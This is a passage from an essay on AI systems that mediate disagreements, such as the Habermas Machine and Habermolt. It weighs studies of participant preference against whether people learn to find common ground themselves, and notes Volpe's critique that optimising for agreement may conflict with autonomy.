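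Some AI systems mediate a disagreement instead of training the people in it. Tessler and colleagues introduced the best-known example, the Habermas Machine, in 2024. Participants write down their opinions on an issue, one model drafts possible group statements, and another predicts how far the participants would endorse them. The participants criticise the result, and the system revises it. The system looks for common ground, which *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) defines as what people accept for the purposes of the discussion, whether or not they deeply believe it.

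*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements, and *Habermolt* (2026) reports that the AI got better ratings than human mediators in a large British study.

Suppose the brother and sister used such a system to decide on their mother's care. It might propose that she stay at home until March with paid help in the evenings, and they might agree immediately. But neither would have had to work out what the other could accept, which is much of what Rehearsal tries to teach.

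A preference for the AI's statements doesn't show whether participants learned to find common ground themselves. The machine wasn't meant to teach them either. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) describes it as serving people who are already informed, without informing them further. Participants might still learn from seeing their opponents' objections worked into a draft they can accept. Researchers could test this by asking groups that had used the machine and groups that hadn't to each write a joint statement on a new issue without its help.

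Habermas's own theory may also count against the Habermas Machine. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted discussion steered towards consensus, and that optimising for agreement may conflict with people's autonomy in reaching it.

*Habermolt* goes further in the other direction by having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. It points out that people who use an AI mediator must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops, and it treats their limited attention as the main constraint. Delegating this work would save time, but reading and answering objections is also the main practice in disagreement that the Habermas Machine gives its users.
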